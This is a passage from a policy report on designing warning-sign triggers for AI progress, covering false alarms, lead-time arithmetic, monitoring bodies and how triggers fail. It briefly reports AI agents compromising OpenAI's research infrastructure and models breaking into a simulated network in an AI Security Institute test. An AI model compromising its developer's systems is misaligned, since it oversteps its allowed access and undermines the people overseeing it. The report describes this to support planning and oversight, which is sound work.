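The quickest way to improve the sign is to cut its false alarms. Reducing them from 20 per cent to 5 would raise the chance of a break after an alarm from 31 per cent to 64, whereas a sign that appeared in every case with a break would raise it only to 36. A second sign as good as the first would also raise the chance to 64 per cent if both appeared and their errors were independent. A rise in AI research automation and a high score on the ministry's own casework would be close to independent, although both would depend on the same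 models.

Checking more often creates more false alarms. If a measure has a 5 per cent chance of giving a false alarm each quarter, there is about a one-in-three chance of at least one within two years. The 80 and 20 per cent are guesses, because nobody has seen AGI arrive. If the sign actually appears in 40 per cent of cases without a break, an alarm would raise the chance of a break only to 18 per cent, which is too low even for the £5 million action. The ministry should try several guesses and trust a trigger only if most of them lead to the same action.

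### Subtracting the lead time

*Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), by the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues, describes a method flood planners can use to decide when to act, with the Rhine delta as its example. Planners list possible actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. They then map which actions could follow which, and start with one that leaves the later ones open. A city might raise its river walls now and keep land free for a barrier in case the sea rises faster than expected.

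Planners decide when to switch to the next action by taking the latest date on which it would still be useful and subtracting the lead time, which is how long a decision takes to have an effect. Under the Environment Agency's plan for the Thames estuary, for example, the government has to choose a long-term replacement or upgrade for the Thames Barrier by about 2040 so that it is ready by about 2070.

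The same calculation applies to a hospital that needs a new backup system running by January 2029. If buying the system takes fourteen months and installing it takes four, the hospital must start by July 2027. If its board also needs two months to decide and the figures arrive a month late, the warning sign has to appear by April 2027.

AI can change far more than the sea level does during a lead time. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate that Kinniment and colleagues measured, an 18-month lead time spans five doublings, or a factor of 2^5 = 32. A three-year budget cycle spans ten doublings, or a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. So an organisation has to set its trigger far below the level that would cause it trouble:

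trigger = level that matters / 2^(lead time / doubling time).

Suppose an agency must have reorganised by the time AI can complete tasks that take a person 1,000 hours, or about six months. The table shows the time horizon at which it has to start:

| Lead time | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Start at | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3-fold | 315 hours | 1.8-fold | 552 hours |
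| 12 months | 10-fold | 99 hours | 3.3-fold | 305 hours |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 31 hours | 6-fold | 168 hours |
| 3 years | 1,024-fold | 1 hour | 35-fold | 28 hours |

METR's latest time horizon is 27 hours, so an agency with an 18-month lead time would have to start in about December. An agency with a three-year budget cycle should have started in about March 2025, when the time horizon was one hour. Even if the time horizon goes back to doubling every seven months, that agency has to start now.

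An agency in this position can shorten its lead time, though a better forecast can't solve its problem. If writing the tender, getting approval and agreeing terms with suppliers in advance cut the lead time from eighteen months to six, the agency could wait until the time horizon reached 315 hours, which at the current pace would be a year later. During that year it would learn whether the trend continued, and if progress stalled, it would have lost only the cost of the paperwork.

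Real work may also lag behind METR's tasks by about eighteen months, as OpenAI's and Google's figures on staff use suggested. That could give the agency more time, but it should check the lag on its own cases before relying on it.

### Who could watch and act

AI companies have the best data and can act on it immediately. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. On 7 August it found early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its safety framework, and moved the model to more secure research environments.

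The computing power used for Astra-class models fell by another 59 per cent over the following week, but researchers switched to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. The evidence triggered action at once, but this hardly reduced the total amount of training and experiments. A planner elsewhere shouldn't assume that a pause on one model will slow AI progress for long.

Governments see much less. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Starting in January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, and a similar Illinois law will take effect. Illinois will also require annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

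Incident reports are useful for security triggers because an incident at one company may warn others of an attack. They are less useful for spotting an acceleration in AI research, which could happen without any incident. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what to measure. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard figures, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms improve. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some AI companies, comparing them to the inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at nuclear plants.

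In its defence law for 2026, the US Congress told the Defense Department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including towards AGI, propose policies for adopting and controlling it, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The report will be most useful to other planners if it names observations that would change the department's decisions. The committee is due to close at the end of 2027, so another body would have to take over responsibility for any trigger in a ten-year plan.

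National AI institutes are the most promising source of warning signs for an ordinary organisation, because they can test models that it can't. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and no active defenders. That April, the institute had only just seen a model beat its small, weakly defended network. If a hospital had agreed in 2025 to practise working without its own network within a month of such a result, it would now be due to start.

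Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. At the current pace of AI progress, planners need to check the warning signs at least every quarter.

### How triggers fail

People can reinterpret a threshold when AI reaches it. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, yet no single event changed policy dramatically. They therefore warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance at the time, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

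Planners can let a warning sign trigger inexpensive actions automatically, but not expensive ones. If a trigger only opens a tender or starts an exercise, a false alarm costs little, and debating first could use up the lead time. For expensive actions, the trigger can require a decision by a fixed date. Anyone who wants to do nothing must then explain in writing why the threshold no longer matters.

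Even experts with private data can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If an action depends on a clear yes or no, planners won't know whether to take it when the answer is only "plausible". They can avoid this by deciding beforehand how to treat an unclear reading, and they should treat it as a yes when the precaution is easy to take.

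The people who hold the data often have an interest in how others read it. A company that is raising money may want its progress to look fast, and one that is resisting regulation may want it to look slow. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on risks from automated R&D did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. METR's own November assessment of Anthropic had the same weakness because of the company's redactions.

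OpenAI says the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Until such a law exists, a company can stop publishing a figure whenever it likes. A trigger that relies on a company's figures should therefore have a second source, and a rule for what happens if the company stops publishing them.

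A trigger can also go off when nobody has the authority to act. A hospital's head of IT may see the warning in March but need approval from a board that meets in June, for money that belongs to next year's budget. The delay alone would cover two or three months of the lead time, and the budget could add a year. The board can prevent this by approving the action and setting aside the money when it sets the trigger. It can write the whole agreement on one page:

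| Part of the agreement | A hospital's trigger for medical transcription |
|---|---|
| Observation | AI transcribes 18 of 20 test recordings without a serious error, in two quarterly tests running |
| Tester | a doctor with no role in buying the system |
| Action | give notice on the present contract and open a tender within 30 days |
| Authority | the chief operating officer, with money that the board has already approved |
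| Unclear result | repeat the test within two weeks, and act if it is still unclear |
| Missed test | the board discusses the contract at its next meeting as if the trigger had gone off |
| Changes to the threshold | once a year, and never between the first high score and the second |
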